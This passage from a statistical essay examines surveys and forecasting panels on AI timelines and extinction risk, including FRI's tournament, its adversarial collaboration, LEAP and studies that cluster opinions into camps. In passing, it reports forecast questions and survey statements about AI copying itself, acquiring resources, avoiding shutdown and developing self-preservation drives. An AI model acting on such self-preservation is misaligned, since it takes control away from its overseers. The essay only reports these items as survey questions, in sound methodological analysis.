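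The middle half of the summit attendees' dates for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) ran from 2031 to 2036, or five to ten years ahead. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little over half the spread of the HLMI timelines that AI authors gave in 2023. If timelines and risk were related in the same way in both populations, and only timelines affected who came to the summit, a correlation of 0.25 among the attendees would correspond to about 0.43 in a group whose timelines varied as much as the AI authors' did. The true figure could be quite different, because people also attend such meetings out of worry, and the summit's definition of AGI was less demanding than the definition of HLMI.

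AI Impacts' published data would allow a better comparison, because all the respondents took the same survey. The 2023 respondents who had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines probably include nearly all the safety researchers in the sample. Around 170 people in that group would have given both an HLMI timeline and an answer about long-run impact, as would about 1,500 other respondents. An analyst could calculate the correlation between the two answers in each group and in the whole sample. If the correlation were 0.40 in the larger group and 0.19 in the smaller one, the analyst would have a good chance of detecting the difference.

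## Small panels of forecasters

Members of a forecasting panel do far more work than respondents to an emailed survey. They may spend weeks reading, writing out their reasons and arguing with each other, so organisers can recruit only a few dozen or a few hundred people and usually choose them by hand. The extra thought should make each answer more reliable, but the sample is small and its members have often influenced one another.

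### The tournament of 2022

FRI ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the tournament for its estimates of biological risk, describes its stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. FRI then put them in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later it merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again.

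Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in discussions over four months, although FRI rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% (confidence interval 0.10% to 0.75%), and the AI experts' was 3% (0.49% to 10%).

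The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but neither median is precise. If both intervals are 95% intervals and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the true ratio could be from 1.3 to 48. The AI experts very probably gave higher estimates, but the tournament can't show whether the typical difference is small or very large.

Recruitment may explain part of it. FRI found experts by advertising and by approaching academic departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. They ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students with a background in synthetic biology. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading danger, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The two groups therefore differed in their social circles as well as their expertise.

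The 169 people also did not all contribute equally. One participant wrote afterwards that his team's comments and messages dwindled during the tournament, and another recalled that only about a third of his group had joined the discussion.

The tournament also shows how little two group averages can reveal about a correlation. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. The experts also gave the higher risk, as the package account predicts. But with only two groups, the averages on any two questions where they disagree will be perfectly correlated, either positively or negatively.

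Accuracy on short-run questions hasn't settled which group to believe. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI scored forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

### How uncertain a small correlation is

The z values used earlier to average correlations across formats also give a confidence interval for a single correlation. The method is due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. For an invented correlation of 0.5 among 22 people, the steps are:

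1. Transform the correlation: z = ½ ln(1.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0.549.
2. Find the standard error, which depends only on the number of people: 1 ÷ √(22 − 3) = 0.229.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors down and up: 0.100 to 0.999.
4. Convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) ÷ (e^(2z) + 1): 0.10 to 0.76.

A correlation of 0.10 would be almost useless for guessing one belief from the other, while 0.76 would be among the strongest in opinion research. A panel of 22 can't distinguish them. The correlations in this table are illustrations, but the numbers of people come from real panels and surveys:

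| People | Same number as | Observed correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | FRI's adversarial collaboration | 0.5 | 0.10 to 0.76 |
| 44 | Bensinger's survey | 0.5 | 0.24 to 0.69 |
| 59 | The existential risk summit of 2026 | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.52 |
| 169 | The tournament | 0.3 | 0.16 to 0.43 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many people. Small samples also exaggerate the effects that reach significance, as in the happiness research. With 22 people, a correlation has to reach 0.42 to differ significantly from zero. If the true correlation is 0.3, only about 27% of such panels will find a significant positive correlation, and all of those will overstate the true value.

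Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) took a different approach to the same problem in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* They simulated samples that grew one person at a time, recalculated the correlation after each addition, and recorded the sample size after which it stayed within a narrow corridor around the true value. In typical cases this took close to 250 people. Schönbrodt explains in the notes to *corEvol*, the corrected version of their code, that a misplaced parenthesis had made the original program measure the width of the corridor in plain correlations instead of z values.

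The figure of 250 people is a rule of thumb that depends on how much sampling error a researcher will tolerate. By Fisher's method, a correlation of 0.3 among 250 people has a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.41. That is enough to establish that two beliefs go together, but not whether the link is weak or moderate.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

After the tournament, some readers suspected that the two sides had failed to converge because they hadn't engaged with each other enough. FRI therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study, its adversarial collaboration, in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how they chose the 22 participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 "sceptics" had all put the chance of extinction through AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety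 researchers and generalists whom FRI expected to put it above 10%. FRI started its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| | Median at the start | Range at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
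|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

FRI looked for people below 1% and people above 10%, and left out everyone it expected to fall in between. Every member of the concerned group gave a higher number than every sceptic, both before and after eight weeks of discussion, so anyone who plotted the answers without knowing how the participants were chosen would see two camps. The median AI expert in the tournament (3%) and a typical respondent to the 2023 AI Impacts survey (median 5%) would not have qualified for either group.

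Choosing people from the two ends also inflates correlations, as happens when only people with extreme views reply to a survey. Psychologists call this the extreme groups approach, which Kristopher Preacher and three co-authors criticised in a 2005 article, *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*. The approach makes a relationship easier to detect in a small sample, but without people in the middle, researchers can't check whether the relationship is a straight line. In the following illustration, beliefs about risk and timelines have a correlation of 0.30 in the whole field, and a researcher recruits equal numbers from the two ends of opinion on risk.

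| People recruited | Correlation in the sample |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.30 |
| The most and least worried quarters | 0.39 |
| The most and least worried tenths | 0.49 |
| The most and least worried twentieths | 0.55 |

The difficulty is greater still because FRI's groups differed in more than their views on risk. One consisted mostly of superforecasters, and the other of people recommended by funders and researchers concerned about AI. If the groups' averages are two within-group standard deviations apart on risk and one apart on timelines, and the two beliefs are unrelated within each group, the pooled correlation is 0.32. That correlation comes entirely from how the groups were recruited.

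FRI has published the participants' anonymised answers in a repository, *adversarial collab*, so an analyst could instead calculate correlations within each camp. The difference between the camps would then not affect the correlations, but each correlation would be based on only 11 people. With 11 people, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.85.

The study did not set out to measure a correlation in the field, so none of this is a flaw in it. To learn why one thoughtful person says 0.1% and another says 25%, researchers need to include both, and a dozen people at 5% would have helped little. The main measurements also compared answers from the same person. FRI asked participants how likely some event was by 2030 and what their risk estimate would be if it happened. Those answers describe that person's reasoning, regardless of how FRI recruited them.

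### What the two groups disagreed about

Events before 2030 explained little of the disagreement. The best question FRI found for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points, mainly because concerned participants would become a little less worried if no such abilities appeared.

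Which group had shorter timelines depended on the question. FRI defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of existing by 2100, slightly more than the median concerned participant's 88%. FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

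An analyst who pooled the 22 people could therefore report either that timelines have almost nothing to do with risk or that the two camps' timelines are centuries apart, depending on the question used. Neither question tests the relationship well. Two groups that both give around 90% by 2100 may still expect very different dates within the century. The displacement question overlaps with the risk itself, because anyone who expects AI to wipe out humanity on its own initiative by 2100 must also expect it to gain the upper hand by then, so part of that correlation is built into the wording.

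Several sceptics gave reasons why powerful AI might not take over quickly, which could reconcile their two seemingly conflicting answers. Some thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still need humans. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned.

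Disagreement about risk shrank as FRI asked about a broader set of bad outcomes and a later deadline. In this table, the broader set includes extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population and a severe drop in well-being.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 25% | 0.1% | 250 | 25 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
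| Any of the broader set before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the broader set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

The choice of scale matters in the first three rows, where the gap falls by a factor of more than 50 when measured as a ratio but barely changes in percentage points. On either scale, the groups' forecasts are much closer over a thousand years, because the concerned participants expect most of the danger before 2100 and the sceptics spread it over the following centuries. For the years from 2200 to 3023, the sceptics' median was 20% and the concerned group's was 1%.

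So a large part of this dispute was about when AI would become dangerous. That supports a link between timelines and estimates of risk by 2100 among these 22 people, but in a survey limited to extinction this century, their dispute would look like one about whether AI is dangerous.

### People who influence each other

Fisher's formula assumes that each person's answers are independent of everyone else's, which isn't true of panelists who talk to each other. If a persuasive member convinces ten others that AI will arrive in 2035, their eleven answers provide little more evidence than one.

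Statisticians allow for this by converting the number of people into an effective number. Suppose a panel consists of teams of m people, and a share s of the variation in an answer lies between teams. For the average answer,

effective number = number of people ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × s)

With 160 people in teams of 16 and s = 0.2, the panel's average is only as precise as one from 40 independent people. Mild influence within teams reduces the precision of correlations less. If the teams' shared views on timelines are unrelated to their shared views on risk, the formula for a correlation replaces s with the product of the values of s for timelines and risk. If both values are 0.2, the 160 people count as 100 independent people. If both are 0.5, they count as 34, and the interval around a correlation of 0.3 runs from −0.04 to 0.58, compared with 0.15 to 0.43 for 160 independent people.

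Discussion can also shift the correlation between beliefs. A team that adopts the whole outlook of its most talkative member, both early dates and high risk, adds to the between-group covariance. If enough teams do this, the view that these beliefs come as a package will look better supported after the debate than before it. An analyst should therefore prefer the individual forecasts made before people met their teams.

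Even the forecasters' estimates are not fully independent. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%. Participants who relied on that figure gave similar risk estimates whatever their timelines, which would tend to weaken the correlation between timelines and risk. Forecasters also see the same news. During the adversarial collaboration, six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the policy response to AI that followed the release of GPT-4.

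The collaboration also produced direct evidence that people expect to follow their peers. FRI asked what participants would think if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own risk estimates by 2030. The median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants most likely made the reasonable assumption that trusted experts who changed their minds would probably have learned something important. But if eleven people's estimates depend so heavily on the same five researchers, those estimates are not independent.

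Counting pairs can hide how small a panel is. FRI compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, which makes 121 pairs, and the METR question was the most useful one for 49 of them. But the pairs include only 22 people, each of whom appears in 11 pairs, so one participant with unusual views could change the result for all 11.

### A larger panel with repeated waves

LEAP, FRI's monthly panel, is much larger and avoids some of these weaknesses. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

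FRI selects the experts for their standing. More than half of the panel's computer scientists are professors, most of them at top-20 institutions. LEAP is therefore a good source on what prominent people think, but it isn't a random sample of any profession. FRI also chooses the mix of professions, which affects any pooled correlation.

Repeated survey waves let researchers track individuals' forecasts over time. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both Wave 1, in the summer of 2025, and Wave 8, in April and May 2026. Each time, they forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale that compares it with earlier technologies. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast.

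How much this apparent stability implies about reliability depends on how much people differed in the first place. If the forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between the two waves. If the standard deviation is 0.7, the correlation is only about 0.2, because with forecasts that close together, a person could stay within a point of the old answer almost by chance.

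### A date with a condition attached

Wave 8 also produced LEAP's main timeline result. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. As with LEAP's scenario question, panelists forecast the panel's own verdict, in this case whether more than half of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance, as did the superforecasters. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

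If we treat the medians as one person's answers, the chance of agreement by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and it passes 50% only in the late 2050s. So 2050 is not the year when the experts think AGI becomes more likely than not.

Asking for a date on the assumption that AGI arrives causes a bigger problem when the dates are correlated with risk. Suppose a panelist named Ann gives AGI a 90% chance before 2100 and, if it comes, a median date of 2055. Another, Ben, gives it only a 20% chance, but he thinks that if it comes, a breakthrough will bring it early, so his median date is 2045. Both put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AGI comes and zero if it doesn't. Ann's overall risk is therefore 9% and Ben's is 2%, even though Ben's date is earlier.

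Judged by the conditional dates, Ben has the shorter timeline. He also has the lower risk estimate, so the pair contributes to a negative correlation. But Ann gives AGI a 45% chance by 2055 and Ben can give it at most 20%, so she expects it sooner. Ben's main reason for being relaxed is his doubt that AGI will come this century, which his risk estimate includes but his conditional date leaves out.

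The condition also narrows the range of dates. A panelist who would name 2200 without it has to name a year before 2100, which is much closer to the answers of people who expect AGI in the 2040s. A narrower range usually weakens a correlation.

The analyst can avoid both problems by multiplying each person's probability of AGI before 2100 by their probability that it arrives before an earlier year, such as 2050, given that it arrives before 2100. The product is the person's unconditional probability of AGI before that earlier year, and a higher value means they expect AGI sooner.

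The risk answers need the same treatment. In Wave 9, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

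The typical expert therefore thinks that faster progress means more danger. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters likewise more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI when told to assume AGI by 2070. But these findings concern how a person's own beliefs are connected, and they don't show that people who expect rapid progress are more worried than other people.

Suppose every panelist accepts the 2% and the 10% and allows for no other scenarios. A panelist who gives rapid progress a 10% chance then has an overall risk estimate of 2.8%, and one who gives it a 60% chance has an estimate of 6.8%. Across the panel, the probability of rapid progress and the overall risk estimate have a correlation of 1. But if the analyst used only the risk given rapid progress, every panelist's answer would be 10%, and there would be no correlation.

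LEAP could provide a fairly good test of how timelines and risk estimates are related, because the same panelists answered the timeline question in April or May 2026 and the risk questions a few weeks later, too far apart for the first answer to anchor the later ones. An analyst would need each panelist's own probabilities for the different speeds of progress to calculate an overall risk from their answers for each scenario. If 264 people had answered every question, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.41.

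## From correlated answers to claimed clusters

FRI picked people for its adversarial collaboration because they disagreed, so its two camps can't show whether experts in general form camps. Field claims that they do, and calls the two worldviews "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". In the first view, AI is software like any other, people can switch it off, and its dangers are overblown. In the second, advanced AI will develop drives of its own and is more like a new species.

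### How Field arrived at two worldviews

Field calculated correlations from the 1-to-5 ratings of his nine statements and drew a network, linking two items if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant (p below 0.05). The network contains only the five statements with the strongest correlations, plus the "timelines" variable. Three of the five belong to the tool view: future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, catastrophic risks are overstated, and we can always turn AIs off. The other two belong to the agent view: advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

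Chance is unlikely to explain this network. With 111 respondents, two unrelated answers would have a correlation of at least 0.25 in either direction only about 0.8% of the time. Nine statements and the timelines variable make 45 pairs, so chance would produce about 0.4 false links on average. Some respondents dropped out, and Field's percentages for each profession match a total of 86 people. With 86 people, chance would produce about 0.9 false links, still far too few to make a network.

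A more serious problem is that the network groups statements, whereas the claim is about people. Suppose that experts differ only in how worried they are, with worry following a single bell curve, and that each of the five statements has a correlation of 0.6 with worry, negative for the three dismissive ones. Any two statements on the same side then have a correlation of 0.36, and any two on opposite sides −0.36. Field's rule, read literally, draws lines only for correlations of +0.25 or more. The diagram would therefore show two separate clumps of statements, even though the experts form no camps.

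The agent view is also largely a denial of the tool view, as one would expect if the two clumps were opposite ends of a single scale. If AIs will be tools without goals or drives, they won't develop drives for self-preservation. If catastrophic risks are overstated, researchers have less reason to be concerned about them.

Showing only the strongest items makes the beliefs look more coherent than they are. If all 45 pairs had a true correlation of 0.20, about 13 would reach 0.25 by chance in a sample of 111 people, and their average correlation would be 0.31. Field's choice also leaves out the belief that some AIs could have a welfare that matters. Field reports that this belief has minimal correlations with the others, although we might expect someone who sees AI as an agent to hold it.

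The timelines variable records when people want AGI built. Worried people's preference for a later date is hardly a separate belief about the world, so its link with worry adds little to the evidence for a worldview. The link also doesn't show when worried or unworried people expect AGI.

Field's published statistics also allow a rough check for a gap between the camps. For each statement, he gives the mean, the standard deviation and the percentage who agreed, and only some distributions of answers across the five options fit all three numbers. The last column below is calculated from those figures.

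| Statement | Agreed | Share who can have answered "neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 20% to 46% |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 9% to 38% |
| We can always turn AIs off | 35% | 0% to 33% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 22% to 38% |
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 0% to 14% |

At least a fifth of the experts chose the midpoint on the statement that gives the tool view its name. Opinion on the off switch could be much more sharply split, since the figures are compatible with no neutral answers. The table also shows that many people mixed the two views. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, which is reasonable for someone who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated.

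The remaining correlations are between beliefs that differ in content. Experts who think AIs will have no goals of their own also tend to think the risks are overstated, which makes sense because the first belief is a reason for the second. Part of this correlation probably comes from the few safety researchers in the sample. Familiarity with AI safety is also loosely related to these beliefs. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence" had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that risks are overstated, which means it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

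Field also argues that the worldviews must be robust because people hardly changed their ratings after reading one of four very different texts. But five minutes of reading probably wouldn't change the ratings of people in the middle of a continuous range either.

### Why clustering methods always find clusters

Field could have applied a clustering method to the respondents. In k-means, a popular method, the analyst first chooses the number of groups. With two groups, the program places two centres among the respondents, assigns each person to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. This procedure cannot show that the respondents form a single group.

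If opinion follows a single bell curve, k-means with two clusters splits it at the mean. The averages of the two halves are 1.6 standard deviations apart, or 2.6 if measured by the standard deviation within each half, which is narrower than the whole curve. An analyst who then tests whether the two "camps" differ will get an extremely small p-value, but the test is circular because k-means splits the data to make the groups as different as possible.

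The same thing happens with two beliefs. Suppose shorter timelines and higher risk estimates have a correlation of 0.40, and the responses form a single tilted ellipse when plotted. K-means cuts the ellipse across its long axis, producing one group with short timelines and high risk estimates and another with long timelines and low risk estimates. The group averages are 1.3 standard deviations apart on each belief, while the correlation within each group is only −0.08. The analyst could report that the whole relation between timelines and risk comes from a division into two camps, when k-means created the camps by splitting a single correlated population.

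In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) point out that critics have made this objection to clustering for decades. Psychologists and psychiatrists face a similar question about whether people with autism or ADHD form a distinct category or are at one end of a range that includes everyone. Toffalini and colleagues argue that clustering methods impose categories on the data and only weakly test whether those categories exist. Common methods also tend to find too many clusters in the kind of uneven data that questionnaires produce.

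### Looking for two peaks

The most direct test is to plot the answers and look for two peaks with a dip between them. Unfortunately, two real groups produce a dip only if they are far enough apart. Take two equally large groups whose answers follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of a and −a. *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition* (2016) has a short proof that such a mixture has two peaks if a is greater than 1. It relies on the curvature of the combined density at the midpoint between the groups:

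curvature at the midpoint = (a² − 1) × a positive number

Positive curvature means the midpoint is the bottom of a dip. This requires a to be greater than 1, so the averages must be more than 2 standard deviations apart. At 2 or less, the groups merge into a single hump.

Unequal groups have to be further apart. *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) notes that with averages 3 standard deviations apart, a second peak appears only once the smaller group makes up about 20% of the total. The same calculation gives the distances for other shares:

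| Share of the smaller camp | Distance needed for two peaks |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 standard deviations |
| 20% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 3% | 3.8 |

A small but very distinct community, such as AI safety researchers in a survey of the whole field, could therefore be invisible in a plot of answers to any one question, because it would only slightly lengthen one tail of the distribution.

Combining several answers can reveal two camps that no single question shows. *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* extends the rule of 2 standard deviations to any number of measurements by using a combined distance that allows for the correlations within groups. Two camps that are 1.5 standard deviations apart on timelines and 1.5 on risk form one hump on either question alone. If the two answers are uncorrelated within each camp, the combined distance is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1, so a plot of both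 answers has two peaks. With five uncorrelated questions, a distance of 1 on each is enough, because √5 is 2.2. But if the five answers have correlations of 0.3 within each camp, the combined distance is only 1.5, and the two peaks merge into one.

Rounding can also create false peaks. Survey respondents tend to give round numbers, so a plot of their estimates of extinction risk has spikes at 5%, 10% and 50% whatever they believe. An analyst should group the answers into ranges wide enough to absorb this rounding before counting peaks.

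### Classes or a continuous scale

Latent class analysis is a more elaborate way to look for groups. It assumes that each person belongs to one of several unseen classes and that, within a class, a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their answers to the others. A program estimates how large each class is and how likely its members are to give each answer. Analysts compare models with different numbers of classes using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises complexity:

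BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + number of parameters × ln(number of people)

The log-likelihood measures how well the model predicts the answers, and the model with the lowest BIC wins.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, used this method on 5,255 American adults whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024. They analysed nine questions. Six were about worries such as impersonation, inaccurate information and job losses, and the other three were about excitement, trust and regulation. None was about extinction or timelines. They settled on four classes:

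| Class | Share | Typical answer about the six worries |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Widely spread, about half "not at all" or "not too concerned" |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" |

Rafe and colleagues conclude that Americans form qualitatively distinct groups rather than lying on a single continuum from low to high concern. Their own results give reasons to doubt this. The classes follow the steps of the answer scale almost exactly, as they would if the method had cut a continuous range of concern into four pieces. The "extremely concerned" class may also include people who habitually choose the last option.

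Rafe and colleagues chose four classes because further classes improved the fit less and because the smallest of five would have contained only 1.5% of the sample. The BIC was not lowest at four. It kept improving with every added class, falling from 114,064 for one class to 97,584 for seven. A continuum would produce this pattern, because dividing it into more classes always approximates it better. If the classes were real, the improvement should stop once the model included them all.

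The model assumes that answers are unrelated within each class, but in 26 of the 36 pairs of questions they were still related. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to questions that share an answer scale, and they may be right. The same pattern would also appear if the classes were slices of a continuum, because people within one slice still differ in how worried they are.

To decide between the two explanations, an analyst has to fit a continuous factor model to the same answers. Such a model gives each person a position on a scale of concern instead of a class. For these nine questions it would need about 39 parameters: 30 for how common each answer is, and 9 for how strongly each question depends on the scale. The four-class model needs 123, which makes its BIC penalty about 720 points larger. The continuous model would therefore have the better BIC even if it fitted the answers somewhat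 worse. Rafe and colleagues compared only models with different numbers of classes.

One of their results doesn't fit a single scale. Moderate Skeptics rated AI's driving, relative to human driving, lower than any other class did, including the Extreme Alarm class, whose rating was more than three standard errors higher. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to Moderate Skeptics having the second-highest distrust of AI, but by their own figures 46% of Moderate Skeptics distrust it, compared with 68% of the Concerned Pragmatists and 79% of the Extreme Alarm class. Whatever the cause, the result shows that attitudes to AI have more than one dimension, but two continuous scales could produce it as easily as separate classes could.

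Other surveys yield different classes. Rafe and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 2,700 American adults by Bao and colleagues, which asked about benefits as well as risks. It found five segments: negative (33%), ambivalent (29%), tepid (24%), ambiguous (8%) and indifferent (7%). Neither study found a purely positive group, so neither supports the idea that the public is split into two opposed camps.

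*Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) sorted Latin American survey respondents into four classes by their demographics, economic outlook, political attitudes and trust in institutions. It left their fear of losing jobs to AI out of the sorting and then compared that fear across the classes, which avoids the circularity of comparing groups on the answers that defined them. In surveys from 2017 to 2023, the class labelled "Disillusioned Pessimists" was consistently the most afraid. This is good evidence that fear of AI goes with wider distrust and economic gloom. It can't show that people fall into camps in their opinions about AI, because the classes weren't built from those opinions.

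### Comparison with data that have no clusters

The psychologist Paul Meehl developed taxometric analysis for psychiatric diagnoses, to test for a boundary between groups. In one version, the analyst sorts people by one answer, such as their timeline, cuts the list at one point after another, and each time subtracts the average risk estimate below the cut from the average above it. If there are two camps, the difference is largest when the cut falls between them. In the earlier illustration of two round clusters, it is 1.7 standard deviations for a cut in the middle and 0.9 for a cut 1.5 standard deviations towards one end. On a single ellipse with a correlation of 0.40, the difference is smallest in the middle, at 0.64, and rises to 0.83 at the outer cut.

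Real answers never follow either pattern perfectly, so analysts simulate data for comparison. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* describes the usual procedure. The researchers generated two artificial populations of 100,000 people, one with categories and one with a continuous trait, and gave both the same skew and correlations as the real data. They then drew 100 samples from each, all the same size as the real one, and checked which set the real results resembled.

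Matching the skew of the real answers in simulated comparison data is especially important for AI risk, where most estimates are low and a few are very high. *Pothead or pot smoker?*, a study of cannabis dependence, warns that skewed answers can produce a peak in a taxometric test even when no category exists. An analyst who compared extinction estimates with data simulated from a bell curve might mistake the long tail of a skewed distribution for a small, separate group of pessimists.

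Latent class modeling and taxometric tests can give different results for the same people. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, a study of how children understand scientific ideas, used both methods. On an index from 0 (a continuum) to 1 (categories), three versions of the taxometric test gave 0.57, 0.44 and 0.62, which the researchers called ambiguous. *Probing the overarching continuum theory* clustered children with autism or ADHD, then added an unplanned taxometric test because the clusters differed in severity. The four classes of AI concern should also be checked with a taxometric test.

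Taxometric tests need at least about 300 people, questions with four or more answer options, and candidate groups at least 1.25 standard deviations apart on each question. Field's sample is too small. Pew's is large enough, and six of the nine questions that Rafe and colleagues used have five options.

Even a well-designed test for categories fails if researchers build the categories into the sample. Toffalini and colleagues simulated a trait with no boundary, sampled imaginary patients and non-patients separately, and merged the two groups. The tests consistently reported a category that didn't exist. Toffalini and colleagues also reviewed ten real studies of whether a disorder is a separate category. All five that had not merged such groups found a continuum, and four of the five that had merged them found a category. These studies are weaker evidence than the simulations, because the four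 that found a category were all about autism and the five that had not merged groups were about ADHD or language impairment, so the disorder could also explain the difference. An AI survey that combines conference authors with people from a safety fellowship has the same flaw, though the smaller the second group is, the less this matters.

Analysts often defend their clusters by finding them again in new samples. For instance, Rafe and colleagues recovered four classes after leaving out any one of the nine questions, and found similar classes among Republicans and Democrats. This rules out a fluke but not a continuum, because slices of a continuum are also reproducible. K-means with two clusters, for example, will split every new bell curve at its mean.

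The position of the boundary is more informative. If a new sample is half a standard deviation more worried on average, a boundary drawn through a continuum also moves by half a standard deviation, but a boundary between real camps stays in the gap between them. For example, with camps 4 standard deviations apart, raising the worried camp's share from 50% to 70% moves the overall average by 0.8 standard deviations but the k-means boundary by only about 0.05.

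### Real camps that the data hide

Clustering methods can also miss groups that exist. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, created artificial datasets with known groups and counted how often common methods detected them. These methods usually found groups 4 standard deviations apart when each had 20 people. Methods that allow a person to belong partly to several groups could find groups about 3 standard deviations apart. Beyond 20 to 30 people per group, adding more hardly helped, because a larger sample doesn't move overlapping groups apart.

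If Field had clustered his 111 respondents, the sample would therefore have been large enough to detect very distinct camps of roughly equal size. But a failure to find clusters would have been little evidence against camps 2 standard deviations apart. Analysts commonly judge clusters by the silhouette coefficient, which compares how close people are to their own group and to the nearest other group. Dalmaijer and colleagues found that, at the usual threshold of 0.5, the coefficient missed the real groups in every raw dataset in one series of simulations.

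Random error makes this worse. It weakens correlations, as shown earlier, and it also fills in the gap between camps. Suppose two equal camps are 3 standard deviations apart in what they believe, so that a plot of their beliefs would have two peaks. Now let random error add twice the variance that exists within each camp. The variance within a camp triples, its standard deviation rises by a factor of √3, or 1.73, and the distance between the camps becomes

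3 ÷ 1.73 = 1.73 standard deviations

This is below 2, so the plot of recorded answers has a single hump. The error in this illustration gives the question a reliability of 0.62, about the same as the 0.6 assumed for timelines in earlier examples. One ordinary survey question could therefore fail to reveal two camps whose true views are far apart.

Averaging answers to several questions can make the gap between the camps visible again. With two equally good questions, the average has half the error variance, which puts the camps 2.1 standard deviations apart, just enough for a shallow dip between them. With four questions, the distance is 2.4. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of a habit that affects a person's answers to every question, which would still hide the gap.

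### Optimists who see a risk of extinction

The two camps look obvious in public debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a set of language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 were pessimistic and only 16 were neutral. By comparison, 33 of the 98 conclusions about AI's effect on human relationships were neutral.

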